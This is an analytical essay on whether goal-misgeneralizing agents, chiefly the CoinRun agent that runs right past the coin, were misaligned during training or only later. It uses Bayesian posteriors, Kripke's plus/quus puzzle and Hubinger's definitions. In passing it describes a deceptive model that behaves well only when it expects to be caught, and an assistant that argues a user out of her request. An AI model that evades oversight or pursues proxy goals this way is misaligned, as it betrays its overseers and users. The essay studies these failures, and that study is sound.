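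Shah and colleagues studied another agent, which trained to visit spheres alongside an expert bot that already knew the right order. The agent learned to follow the bot. It scored well with an expert, but with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a bad order, it kept following and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Whether following served the designers, and so whether the agent was aligned, depended on which bot it followed. The example has a weakness as a defense of the agent, however, because the agent could see its past rewards. Unlike a moth, which has no comparable information about the bark, it had the information it needed to notice that it was going to the wrong places, but it kept following the bot.

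Engineers already talk about parts in this way. A manufacturer may promise that a capacitor will last 2,000 hours at 85°C. If it fails at 130°C, nobody concludes that it was defective when it was sold. But an overheated capacitor breaks, whereas the CoinRun agent continued to play well, so a magnetic compass is a closer match. A compass follows magnetic north, which in many places is close enough to true north for a walker. In the Arctic, between the magnetic pole and the geographic one, it can point south. Most people would say that it was a good compass for a walker in France and is useless there, while accepting that it followed the same substitute for true north in both places.

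*Admissibility Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that, once a system acts in the world, alignment can't be a property of its internals or its training alone. It proposes evaluating the distribution of outcomes that a policy produces under uncertainty, including the effect of human intervention, instead of treating alignment as a yes-or-no attribute of an artifact. This is mainly a recommendation about what to evaluate before relying on a system. A supporter of the retrospective verdict could adopt every recommended test and still think that any fault the tests reveal lies in the weights.

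The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts a model as misaligned when it "acquires goals that conflict with the intentions of its developers". It presents the CoinRun experiment as a case in which the agent drew an incorrect general lesson from its training data. Since an agent draws its lessons in training, this suggests that it was misaligned before the test, but that depends on what "conflict" means. Two people who both want to take the northbound train have no conflict until one of them wants to get off somewhere else. Similarly, going to the right-hand end and getting the coin conflicted only on levels where the agent could do one without the other, and the training levels were not like that. The agent's goal therefore conflicted with its developers' intentions in training if goals conflict whenever they *could* lead to different actions, but not if they conflict only when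 they do.

### Sending the agent back to its training levels

So far, "aligned in training and misaligned later" has covered two different claims. Suppose on Monday the agent plays levels with the coin at the end, on Tuesday it plays levels with the coin moved, and on Wednesday it plays the old levels again.

| Day | Time-indexed verdict | Distribution-indexed verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Aligned | Aligned on the old levels, misaligned on the new ones |
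| Tuesday | Misaligned | Aligned on the old levels, misaligned on the new ones |
| Wednesday | Aligned again | Aligned on the old levels, misaligned on the new ones |

The time-indexed verdict implies that the agent became aligned again on Wednesday, although nobody had repaired it. Under the distribution-indexed verdict, its alignment did not change that week, so strictly it never became misaligned.

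Using the earlier score $m(\pi,\mu)$, the chance that agent $\pi$ runs past the coin on a level drawn from distribution $\mu$, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, we can write the two verdicts side by side:

$$\text{aligned at time } t:\ \ m(\pi,\mu_t)\le\varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{aligned relative to } \mu:\ \ m(\pi,\mu)\le\varepsilon$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the distribution of levels that the agent meets at time $t$. Calling the agent aligned or misaligned at time $t$ therefore means calling it aligned or misaligned on $\mu_t$. Similarly, if Socrates's height is fixed, whether he is taller than 170 centimeters never changes, and he stops being taller than Theaetetus only because Theaetetus grows.

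It sounds strange to say that the agent became aligned again when it returned to easier levels, partly because the verb "align" suggests something that people do to an agent. A company that only gave its agent easier levels could not credibly claim to have realigned it. The description is still consistent, just as a compass that was useless in the Arctic works again in France without any repair. But people usually ask whether an agent is aligned because they want to know whether to trust it in the future, and returning to easier levels makes the agent no safer if the coin is moved again.

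The verdict that the agent was aligned at one time and misaligned at another must also be specific to each running copy. A company can run the same weights in two places at once, with the coin at the end of the level in one and moved in the other. If the verdict applied to the weights themselves, they would be aligned and misaligned at the same moment.

Even for a single copy, it may be hard to say when the agent became misaligned. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* defines the shift by the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, which is $\alpha$ in training and a larger number $\beta$ in deployment. The risk is greatest when $\alpha$ is close to zero, and the failure is most worrying when $\beta$ is close to one, but intermediate values are possible. Suppose the agent misses 80% of moved coins and never misses one at the end wall. If 1% of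 levels have a moved coin, it fails on 0.8% of levels, and if half of them do, it fails on 40%. If the share rises by one percentage point a day, the failure rate will eventually exceed any tolerance below 80%, but the date will depend on the tolerance as much as on the agent. The distribution-indexed verdict also needs a tolerance, but it gives one answer for each mixture of levels and doesn't require us to describe a slow drift as an event in the agent's history.

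Sometimes the agent itself causes the shift. In another game built by Shah and colleagues, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy a monster on contact. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful, then let it play for 200 steps. Trained agents often destroyed all the monsters after the first 25 steps, and this agent kept gathering shields it no longer needed when it could have been collecting apples. On the time-indexed verdict, its own success made it misaligned in the middle of an episode. It is hard to blame an outside event, because surviving the monsters was part of what its designers wanted. If doing well leads an agent into conditions where it serves its designers badly, it had a problem they would have wanted to know about at the start.

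The distribution-indexed verdict therefore has fewer difficulties than the time-indexed one, but it supports less of the claim that the agent *became* misaligned. On both the distribution-indexed and retrospective verdicts, the agent was misaligned on levels with moved coins all along, but only on the retrospective verdict do those levels decide whether it was ever aligned.

### Judging without hindsight

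It can seem unfair to call the agent misaligned because of something that happened after training. Großmann (2026) gives a principled basis for this complaint in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, noting that "misaligned" sometimes means that a system departs from a specified target, such as its developer's intentions, and sometimes that it causes harm. Intentions can't be observed directly, and the word can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. If we decide what the intention was only after seeing the outcome, we can call almost any harm unintended. Misalignment then becomes a catch-all explanation for failure that we can't test independently.

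Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, in 2000. Judged by the intentions and knowledge of the time, the system might reasonably have counted as aligned. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm to society, someone who judged by consequences could say the system had been misaligned in 2000. It is also unclear how long such a judge should wait. Großmann compares the case with negligence law, where courts judge an action by what was knowable beforehand and not simply by whether it turned out badly. He argues that alignment should likewise be judged against a target fixed in advance.

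This is a good rule, but it supports the CoinRun agent less than it first appears to. The harm in his example would have come from what many other people did with an invention over many years, so no examination of the system in 2000 could have uncovered it. But the CoinRun agent's tendency to run past coins was already in its weights on the last day of training, and anyone with a level editor could have found it that day. The reward was also for the coin from the first step of training, so nobody had to reinterpret the designers' intentions after the failure to say they wanted the coin.

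The designers also had an easy way to improve the result. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. Shah and colleagues only had to spread the coins over the last fifth of the level for the agent to handle coins anywhere. If we take the comparison with negligence seriously, a careful developer has to make checks that are easy and relevant, and moving the coin was one of them. Hindsight may make this check look more obvious than it was, but both groups ran it before anyone had relied on the agent.

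Negligence is a judgment about people. An inspector who passed a bridge with a hairline crack she could not have seen was not negligent, but the bridge was still cracked. Similarly, the rule against hindsight protects developers from blame for what they couldn't have known, but it doesn't mean their agent was aligned.

The rule also applies to good outcomes. Großmann points out that an aligned system may do harm by accident and a misaligned one may do none. On his principle, the coins that the agent collected in training can't by themselves establish that it was aligned, because they were outcomes. When he discusses goal misgeneralization directly, he writes that finite feedback guarantees neither that a system has learned the intended objective nor that "apparently aligned behavior" will persist outside the conditions of training and evaluation. He doesn't claim that the behavior was real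 alignment that later disappeared.

His argument is stronger for the assistant that books restaurants. Shah and colleagues point out that countless features stay fixed during training, such as the absence of a pandemic or major world war and the low price of clean water in rich countries. A test goal may depend on any of them, and no developer can vary them all. It would be harsh to say that a developer in 2018 should have tested for a pandemic. But in their imagined dialogue, the assistant first goes wrong when the user asks for a video call and it tries to talk her out of it. A tester in 2018 could have made the same request without foreseeing a pandemic. If the assistant would have argued with the tester too, its failure during the pandemic was not just bad timing. If it would have complied in 2018 and argued only in conditions nobody could have reproduced, it is much closer to the Transformer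 case.

Großmann gives another example, in which nobody could have run the relevant test. An AI system helps a drug company optimize an interaction between proteins, and the work is harmless as far as anybody knows. Later a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same help becomes potentially dangerous. The fact that makes the help undesirable didn't exist when the system gave it. It seems more accurate to say that the system was aligned when it helped the company, and that the same help would be misaligned now, than to say that the system was misaligned all along.

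### Whether the indexed verdicts are too cheap

One objection is that every agent is aligned relative to some choice of $\mu$, so saying this of the CoinRun agent doesn't distinguish it from any other agent. An agent that never moves is aligned on levels where the coin drops onto its starting square, and the deceptive model A2 behaves perfectly on inputs where it expects to be caught.

Defenders of the indexed verdicts can answer by putting two conditions on the set. Someone must name it before seeing how the agent performs, a safeguard the disposition argument also needed. The set must also match the agent's intended use, since a company could otherwise name an easy set in advance and pass every time. These conditions rule out the agent that never moves, because nobody wants an agent only for levels where the coin lands on the agent's head. They also rule out A2, unless its developers intend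 to use it only under monitoring it cannot escape.

*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) helps show what meeting the second condition would involve. It describes a learning proxy as a loss function that scores behavior, together with a distribution of data on which the system learns. Even with the right loss function, success on the selected distribution need not mean success in "the situations we care about". The paper therefore proposes a family of proxies, each covering one aspect of the intended behavior with its own loss function, data distribution and limit on acceptable loss. An agent would have to pass on all of them, which is much harder to arrange than success on one convenient set. The phrase "the situations we care about" also implies that some distributions matter more than others. A purely distribution-indexed verdict only lists how the agent does on each, but someone deciding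 whether to use the agent has to know which ones matter.

For the CoinRun agent, the answer depends on what the agent was for. Both research groups had to modify the standard game to put the coin anywhere but the end. Someone who wanted an agent to play the game as published got one that did its job, and for that purpose a level with the coin in the middle is a different game. If the agent was meant to get coins wherever they were, as Langosco and colleagues assumed, the set that matches its use includes levels with moved coins, and it would have failed on that set the day training ended. In that case, a defender of the indexed verdicts who accepts both conditions has to agree with the retrospective verdict about this agent, at least on the question that matters to its users.

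The time-indexed verdict works best when the agent's use changes. Suppose a game studio trains the agent to check that its levels are playable, and its house style is to always put the coin against the end wall. A year later, the studio starts hiding coins in the middle of levels and keeps the old agent to check that players can reach them. The agent was right for the first job but is wrong for the second, even though its weights haven't changed. The studio could date the agent's misalignment to the day the designers changed the levels.

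## The case that training behavior leaves its goal undetermined

The argument from the deceptive model assumes that the CoinRun agent already had the wrong goal in training, but the agent's training runs can't show this. The cautious claim is that an observer cannot tell from those runs which goal the agent had. The bolder claim is that there was no fact about which goal it had.

The CoinRun agent may have had a definite goal in training that its behavior didn't reveal, or there may have been no fact about which goal it had. In the first case, its goal would be like the color of a card in a sealed envelope, which is either red or black even though nobody can see it. In the second, it would be like whether Hamlet had an even number of hairs, which no further evidence could settle because the play leaves it open.

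The flight-booking assistant is like the envelope. Let $c$, $s$ and $n$ be its weights on cost, stops and night flights. The constraints that Shah and colleagues derive from its two training examples reduce to three conditions:

$$s \le 3c, \qquad s \le n - c, \qquad s \le n + c.$$

The traveler's true weights meet all three conditions, as do the learned weights and infinitely many others. We can't tell from the training choices which weights the assistant has, but we can read them in the stored file.

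Some of the remaining uncertainty is harmless, because the assistant would always make the same choices if all three weights were doubled. Other differences in the weights affect its choices only when somebody offers it new flights. Langosco and colleagues take this distinction from research on inferring rewards from behavior, and trace goal misgeneralization to the differences that matter only in new situations.

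### Definition 2.1 and the posterior over goals

Langosco and colleagues state the observer's problem in terms of probability. They consider two kinds of explanation for a trajectory $\tau$, the record of a single run. Either an "agent" pursuing some reward function $R$ produced it, or a "device" $d$ did, which is a rule for responding to inputs with no goal assumed. Each explanation averages over many candidates, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand:

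$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" (Definition 2.1) says that a policy misgeneralizes its goal if, in the test environment, it gets low reward on the intended task and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ holds on average for its runs $\tau$. The inequality means that a run is more probable if the policy has some goal than if it has none.

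Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a small grid, using trajectories they had constructed themselves. Some trajectories went straight to the square where the goal used to be. Their negative log probability, which is lower for more probable trajectories, was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation. Other trajectories moved at random unless they crossed one memorized path. Their figures were 72 and 69, so they were slightly more probable under the device explanation. The definition therefore works for clear cases on a small grid, but Langosco and colleagues concede that in large environments the computation soon becomes intractable and a useful prior over goals is hard to define.

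The definition applies only to test runs, so it doesn't imply anything about what the agent was pursuing in training. However, the same framework gives a rule for updating beliefs about the goal after seeing a run:

$$\eta_{\text{agt}}(R\mid\tau)\;\propto\;p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R).$$

The left-hand side is the posterior probability of each goal given the run. It is proportional to the goal's prior probability times the probability of the run given that goal.

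### What five test runs add

To use this rule, we need a likelihood. A popular choice makes a run exponentially more probable the more return it earns, so that $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\propto\exp(R(\tau))$. Suppose there are only two candidates, "reach the coin" and "go right", and that an observer initially considers them equally likely. Score each run 1 if it achieves the candidate goal and 0 if it doesn't, and assume that the two likelihoods have the same normalizing constant. After $k$ runs the odds are

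$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\tau_1,\dots,\tau_k)}{P(\text{coin}\mid\tau_1,\dots,\tau_k)}=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\exp\big(R_{\text{right}}(\tau_i)-R_{\text{coin}}(\tau_i)\big).$$

| Runs observed | Return for "go right" | Return for "reach the coin" | Odds of "go right" to "reach the coin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 successful training runs | 1 each | 1 each | 1 to 1 |
| Then 5 test runs that miss the coin | 1 each | 0 each | $e^5$, about 148 to 1 |

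Each training run multiplies the odds by $e^0 = 1$, so even a million of them would leave the odds unchanged. Each test run multiplies the odds by $e$.

The figure of 148 depends on the scoring. With the game's own reward of 10, a single test run would give odds of about 22,000 to 1. The figure also assumes equal normalizing constants, which is a simplification on the test levels, where there may be more ways to reach one place than the other. The even odds after training are much more secure, because as long as every possible training run earns the same return under both goals, the constants are equal and the reward scale doesn't matter.

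The observer's posterior after training is therefore the same as the prior. The observer can still favor one goal over the other. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, for example because they use simpler features or can be pursued more often. Someone who had seen many such agents might start at nine to one in favor of "go right", and would still be at nine to one after watching the training runs. Those odds could be reasonable, but they wouldn't be based on this agent's behavior.

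The test runs can't favor "go right" over a third candidate goal, "reach the coin if it is against the end wall, and otherwise go right," because both goals earn a return of 1 on every successful training run and on all five test runs. The weights were the same in training and in the test, so if the agent had one goal throughout, and it was probably "go right" in the test, then it was probably "go right" in training. But concluding that it was probably "go right" in the test depends on giving the third candidate a lower prior. Most people would do so because the third candidate seems contrived, but it is close to what someone has in mind who says that the agent was after the coin until the levels changed.

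More tests can distinguish between some of the goals that still fit an agent's behavior. After the coin experiment, "go right" and "go to the end wall" fit equally well, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall in 114 runs and kept going right in all of them. Yet the network's critic, the part that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest value to positions just before the wall. Different outputs of the same network can therefore be evidence for different goals.

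Training can leave the intended goal unclear too. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting trials in which it had to pass through the red line on the way. They call this goal misgeneralization if the agent was meant to collect lines rather than yellow things, but the training reward fit both goals, so nobody had to decide which was intended.

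### A range of goals in Monster Gridworld

The candidates so far have been separate goals, but training behavior can also fit a continuous range of goals. Monster Gridworld, the game from Shah and colleagues, starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters on a 14-by-14 board. Collecting an apple earns 1 point, running into a monster without a shield loses 1 point, and shields earn nothing. The best policy is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples once they are gone.

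The agent's behavior in its 25-step training episodes fit both the intended goal of preferring shields only when monsters are present and the goal of always preferring them. Let $w$ be the strength of the agent's preference for shields on a board without monsters, from 0 for the intended goal to 1 for the most extreme misgeneralized one. During training, the agent was rarely in a situation where $w$ mattered.

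When Shah and colleagues let the agent play for 200 steps, it collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes, but fewer shields than it would have if it had always preferred them. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had seen boards without monsters, and they played almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

These figures are averages over eight trained agents, so the individual agents may have differed. Still, the result makes it hard to say whether such an agent had the right goal or the wrong one in training. The most accurate description is probably that it values shields somewhat too much when there are no monsters, which makes misalignment a matter of degree.

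The example also shows that feedback can distinguish between goals even when training performance does not. During training, the agent sometimes picked up apples and was rewarded, but it was never rewarded for a shield. Shah and colleagues point out that it therefore had the information it needed to distinguish the goals. An agent that always preferred shields would still have done well in training, so good training scores could not rule out that preference.

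### Plus, quus and grue

All of this is compatible with the agent having had a definite goal that nobody could identify from its runs. A puzzle about arithmetic in Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* supports the bolder claim that there was no fact about which goal it had. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* notes that Kripke offers the puzzle as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke", so its force doesn't depend on whether he read Wittgenstein correctly.

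Kripke supposes that he has never computed 68 + 57, and that both numbers are larger than any he has added before. He answers 125. A skeptic suggests that the answer should have been 5, because what Kripke always meant by "plus" was a different function, "quus":

$$x \oplus y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x,y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Kripke agrees that the skeptic's suggestion is absurd, but if it is false, something about him must make it false. His past answers don't, since every sum he has ever done fits both plus and quus. *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge* (Guardo, 2023) lists other candidates that Kripke rejects, including instructions he has internalized, the greater simplicity of addition, and a special mental state of meaning plus. If nothing makes it true that he meant plus, there was never a fact about which function he meant, so he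 can't have forgotten it.

In CoinRun's version of the puzzle, "reach the coin" corresponds to plus and "go right" to quus. Guardo argues that the puzzle applies equally to old cases, although people usually take it to be about new ones, such as the first sum with large numbers or the first level with a moved coin. Even if Kripke had answered "125" to the same question many times, his answers wouldn't show what he had meant. This matters for CoinRun because the dispute is about the training levels, and reaching the coin on one of them doesn't show that the agent was trying to reach it.

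Feser (2012), in *kripke contra computationalism*, explains why Kripke thought that having a program doesn't make it easier to determine what a machine is computing. On Kripke's view, nothing physical about a computer determines whether it is adding or "quadding", however many outputs we collect. If it displays 5 for a large sum, we can say that it was adding and broke down. But whether an output is a malfunction depends on which program the machine is running, which is what we were trying to determine. Someone could likewise insist that the CoinRun agent was a coin-seeker that malfunctioned whenever the coin moved. This is hard to believe, but we can't refute it by replying that the agent worked properly, because what counts as working properly depends on the agent's goal.

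Nelson Goodman's earlier "grue" puzzle concerns prediction rather than meaning. A thing is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before a certain time, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. We expect the next one to be green, although the grue hypothesis fits the record just as well and predicts blue. Goodman argued that some regularities support predictions and others don't, and that we can't tell which do from the record alone. The contrived third goal for CoinRun resembles grue because it joins two simple goals at the point where the evidence used to stop.

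Goodman's own solution appeals to entrenchment, the fact that people have used "green" in many past predictions and "grue" in hardly any. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, remarks that this solution has received surprisingly little attention. For CoinRun, entrenchment would justify preferring "go right" to the contrived goal. But entrenchment depends on how people have used words, and a network that learned from pictures may not generalize the way our words suggest. Goodman's puzzle therefore supports the cautious claim that training behavior doesn't reveal the goal, while Kripke's is an argument for the stronger claim that there is no goal.

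Kripke's argument may be too strong to be useful here. If it works, it also applies to people, and nobody has ever meant addition by "plus". The CoinRun agent's goal would then be undetermined only in the way that everyone's goals are, and we would still want to distinguish agents that collect the coin when it is moved from agents that don't. Someone who thinks that the CoinRun agent in particular lacked a definite goal needs an argument that applies to simple networks but not to people.

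### What a simple representation is about

Debates about the content of simple representations come closer to this. Suppose part of the CoinRun network activates near the end of a training level and helps steer the agent there. We could say it represents the coin, the end wall, or both together, and the choice affects what the agent was trying to reach.

Fred Dretske proposed that a representation gets its content during a learning period. Suppose a child learns the word "horse" from horses, with a teacher correcting mistakes. After the lessons, the word means horse, and if the child says it on seeing a cow on a dark night, that is an error. The proposal is attractive for the CoinRun agent because training would then determine what its network represents. In training, activity in part of the network coincided with coins, so perhaps that part represented a coin, and in the test it wrongly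 represented one at the empty end wall. The agent would then have been trying to reach the coin all along and would have been mistaken about where it was.

Jerry Fodor objected that there is no principled point at which learning stops and use begins. He also objected that Dretske considered only what happened to be present during the lessons. If a cow had appeared in the dark during the lessons, the child would have said "horse" then too. So even during the lessons, the word was correlated with horses or cows on dark nights, and later calling such a cow "horse" was not an error.

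The first objection is weaker for a frozen agent than for a child, because the agent's weights have a last update. The tree-cutting agent never stops learning, so it has no last update. The second objection is more serious. If someone had moved the coin late in training, the active part of the network would presumably have responded to the end of the level just as it did in the test, which suggests that it never represented the coin. But moving coins during training also changes what the agent learns, and moving them in only 2% of levels made a large difference. Fodor's reply must therefore concern the agent's response to the first few moved coins, before further updates could change that response.

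Dretske later tied content to function, so that a state represents whatever it was recruited to indicate. This might favor the coin, since touching the coin produced the reward. A critic can answer that the wall and the coin always appeared together in training, so responding to the wall would have earned the same reward, and the reward didn't favor tracking one over the other. Each side needs a rule for choosing between them that the training record doesn't contain.

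### Whether goal-directedness can be measured

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, extend this kind of doubt to attempts to measure goals in AI systems. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement shows how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system.

One behavioral measure they criticize counts a system as directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it optimizes for that goal predicts its choices. Their example is a mouse that keeps moving toward some cheese. Its choices may fit the goal of eating this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that satisfies hunger. They see no general way to distinguish a goal described by a list of conditions from one described by the same list with another condition added. In CoinRun, two such goals are "reach the coin"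 and "reach the coin when it is next to a wall".

This problem of granularity limits what we can conclude from the odds of 148 to 1. The odds compare two candidates from a list somebody chose, using a likelihood somebody also chose. But the comparison isn't arbitrary, because anyone who uses the same list and likelihood gets the same answer, and "go right" does predict the test runs better than "reach the coin".

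Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether a network's goal can be identified from its weights. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as evidence that networks don't encode goals directly, since many different settings of the weights can serve the same goal. They admit that the classifiers' own limitations might explain the result, though both a linear and a non-linear version failed.

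The experiment is better evidence for the cautious claim than for the bold one. The researchers knew that each network had learned a definite task, and which task it was. The classifiers' failure therefore shows that the task can be hard to read from the weights, not that there is no definite task. The experiment also tested only one crude way of looking inside a network, and better methods may do better. Rajcic and Søgaard still accept that goal measures may be useful as heuristics, provided that researchers are open about their assumptions.

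Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, argues more modestly that the published examples conclusively show only "behavioral or functional" goal misgeneralization. She quotes Victoria Krakovna, who worked on the study by Shah and colleagues, as saying in an interview that researchers can present a system as having learned the wrong goal but can't say that it has learned a goal at all, since it may just be following the wrong heuristic. Hadshar adds that this distinction may not matter if a capable system behaves as though it had the wrong goal.

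### What the weights settle

The main reply to these doubts is that the weights fix what the agent would do on every input, even if they don't fix the best description of its goal. This is almost literally true of the network that Langosco and colleagues trained, which receives one fixed-size picture at a time and has no memory. The weights $\theta$ determine the probability $\pi_\theta(a\mid o)$ of each move $a$ given a picture $o$. These probabilities and the rules of the game together determine how likely the agent is to run past the coin on any possible level.

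Kripke considered a similar reply to his puzzle, that he meant plus because he was disposed to answer with the sum. As Guardo recounts, the classic objections are that people can't respond to numbers too long to take in (finitude), that they are disposed to make mistakes, and that what somebody would answer is not the same as what they ought to answer (normativity). The first hardly matters for the CoinRun agent, because there are only finitely many images of the size it takes as input and the network has a response to each. The other two still apply. The complete list of responses doesn't mark any of them as a mistake, so we can't tell from it whether running past a coin was a success at one goal or a failure at another.

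A claim about behavior, though, doesn't depend on which actions count as mistakes. On the last day of training, the agent would have run past most moved coins if it had met them, whether we describe it as seeking the right-hand end, following a heuristic, or pursuing the contrived goal. Similarly, even if there is no fact about whether a calculator adds or quadds, there is a fact about what it would display if someone typed in 68 + 57. The retrospective verdict therefore still holds as a claim about what the agent was already disposed to do, provided that levels with moved coins count toward its alignment.

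Even a complete list of an agent's responses can't settle its motives, because two agents could respond identically to every picture and might still have different motives. Suppose one agent plans a route to the right-hand end. The other has a part that training shaped to find coins, but that part responds to end walls and ignores coins anywhere else. On Dretske's theory, the second agent might be trying to reach the coin and be wrong about where it is. If Fodor's objection is right, its "coin detector" was always a wall detector.

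Someone who follows Dennett could argue that the agent's goal was already settled in training. On that view, having a goal just means behaving in ways that the goal predicts well. The agent's full set of responses was in place when training ended, and "go right" predicts them much better than "reach the coin". This would restore the conclusion that the agent had the wrong goal in training, but only for people who accept this view of goals. The view also allows several goals to count as an agent's if they predict its behavior equally well. For the shield-collecting agent, the best prediction comes from a goal partway between the intended one and the most extreme alternative.

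As Christiano words it in the AXRP interview, a system is misaligned if it is not trying to do what we want. By that definition, an agent with no definite goal would have been misaligned from the start, because it isn't trying to do anything in particular. But if small game-playing networks have no definite goals, the same is true of the agent that Shah and colleagues trained with coins in varied places, which collects the coin wherever it is. People who say the original agent was misaligned all along don't usually mean something that is equally true of the agent that learned to get the coin.

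## Which inputs a behavioral definition counts

People who doubt that a game-playing network has motives can still ask whether it was aligned, as long as they judge it by its behavior. The CoinRun agent's weights fix its chance of running past the coin on every possible level, and none of these chances changed when the researchers moved the coin. Supporters of the retrospective verdict and of the time-indexed verdict can agree on all these chances. A behavioral definition therefore gives no verdict until somebody specifies which levels count.

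A woman who says "my dog doesn't bite" leaves open which situations she is talking about. She may mean that the dog has never bitten anyone, that it never will, that it doesn't bite people who treat it normally, or that nothing could make it bite. If the dog is gentle and leads a quiet life, nobody needs to ask which she meant.

### Four readings of "aligned"

Let $f(L)$ be the agent's chance of running past the coin on level $L$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the failure rate we are willing to tolerate. Over its lifetime the agent meets levels $L_1, L_2, \dots, L_N$, and it has met $n$ of them when somebody asks whether it is aligned. The question then has at least four readings:

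$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Record (levels met so far):}\quad & \tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(L_i)\le\varepsilon\\
\text{Lifetime (levels it ever meets):}\quad & \tfrac{1}{N}\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(L_i)\le\varepsilon\\
\text{Distribution (levels drawn from a named } \mu\text{):}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{L\sim\mu}[f(L)]\le\varepsilon\\
\text{All inputs (every possible level):}\quad & \max_{L} f(L)\le\varepsilon
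\end{aligned}
$$

On the record and lifetime readings, whether an agent is aligned depends on which levels it happens to encounter. On the record reading, its status can change as $n$ grows, while on the lifetime reading it has one status for its whole life. On the distribution and all-inputs readings, the agent's history is irrelevant, so a frozen agent's status never changes.

The all-inputs reading uses the worst level because averaging over all possible levels would require a weight for each one, and those weights would amount to a named distribution. Published definitions often allow no failures, which is the same as setting $\varepsilon$ to zero.

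### What Hubinger's definitions leave open

Hubinger's definition of impact alignment, in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, requires only that an agent "doesn't take actions" we would judge bad, without specifying a time period or a set of inputs. The word "would" applies to the people judging, not to the agent, so read literally, the definition concerns the actions the agent actually takes. By the last day of training, the CoinRun agent had taken hardly any bad actions, if running past a coin counts as bad.

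Other parts of the same post suggest that he means more than the record. He argues that an agent that has a good objective and pursues it effectively, even off-distribution, "will actually always take aligned actions." "Always" covers at least the agent's deployment and may also cover situations that never arise.

Hubinger's definition of intent alignment depends on inputs in two places. An agent is intent aligned if perfectly pursuing its behavioral objective would involve nothing that we would judge bad. Hubinger wants to describe what the agent would do if it never made mistakes. For a more rigorous version, he suggests imagining "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning, a method of inferring a goal from behavior, in the limit of infinite data. To apply the definition, we first infer a goal from the agent's behavior on some inputs. We then need a set of inputs on which to judge whether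 a perfect pursuer of that goal would do anything bad.

An infinite amount of data doesn't settle the first step, because the data could all come from levels with the coin at the end, where "reach the coin" and "go right" both fit every run. The CoinRun agent can therefore get different verdicts from the same definition:

| Levels used to infer the goal | Judged on levels with the coin at the end | Judged on levels with the coin anywhere |
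|---|---|---|
| Coin always at the end | Intent aligned | No answer, since both goals fit |
| Coin anywhere | Intent aligned | Not intent aligned |

In the lower left entry, we watch the agent on varied levels and infer that it is trying to go right, but even a perfect attempt would do nothing bad as long as every coin is at the right-hand end. To detect the CoinRun agent's fault with intent alignment, we have to include moved coins at both steps.

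A reviewer commenting under Hubinger's definitions similarly complains that it is far from clear what "perfect inverse reinforcement learning" is. The reviewer also finds it unclear what performing "well" off-distribution could mean, since no agent can do very well there unless something still constrains the distribution. The reviewer guesses that Hubinger has in mind an agent that keeps learning, one that detects unfamiliar inputs and fails gracefully, or some combination of the two. Both complaints are fair, though an inexact definition can still be useful.

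Langosco and colleagues use the term "behavioral objective" more narrowly, for the reward that an agent appears to optimize after its environment has changed and its intended reward has dropped (Definition 2.1). They therefore look for the CoinRun agent's behavioral objective only in the test, where it is something like going right. Using the term this way doesn't commit them to any view about which reward the agent appeared to optimize in training.

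### The exchange about infinite data

Readers of Hubinger's post asked him about the missing inputs. Their questions concerned outer alignment, a property of the training objective rather than the trained agent. Hubinger calls an objective outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data," is intent aligned.

One commenter asked which distribution the infinite data come from and what "off-distribution" is relative to. Hubinger added a footnote saying that he means a model with optimal loss on every data point it ever encounters, where loss is a measure of error. For reinforcement learning, he means one that follows the optimal policy for the environment it actually experiences.

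A follow-up comment suggested that Hubinger must mean every data point the model *could* encounter, since a model will only ever meet a finite number of inputs and could otherwise score perfectly by memorizing the answers. Hubinger disagreed, saying that this version is stronger than he needs and harder to define, because it relies on a counterfactual. He needs the best answer only for the inputs the model is "ever actually given at any point." Asked whether this includes deployment, he said it does, though he agreed that the question gets tricky there.

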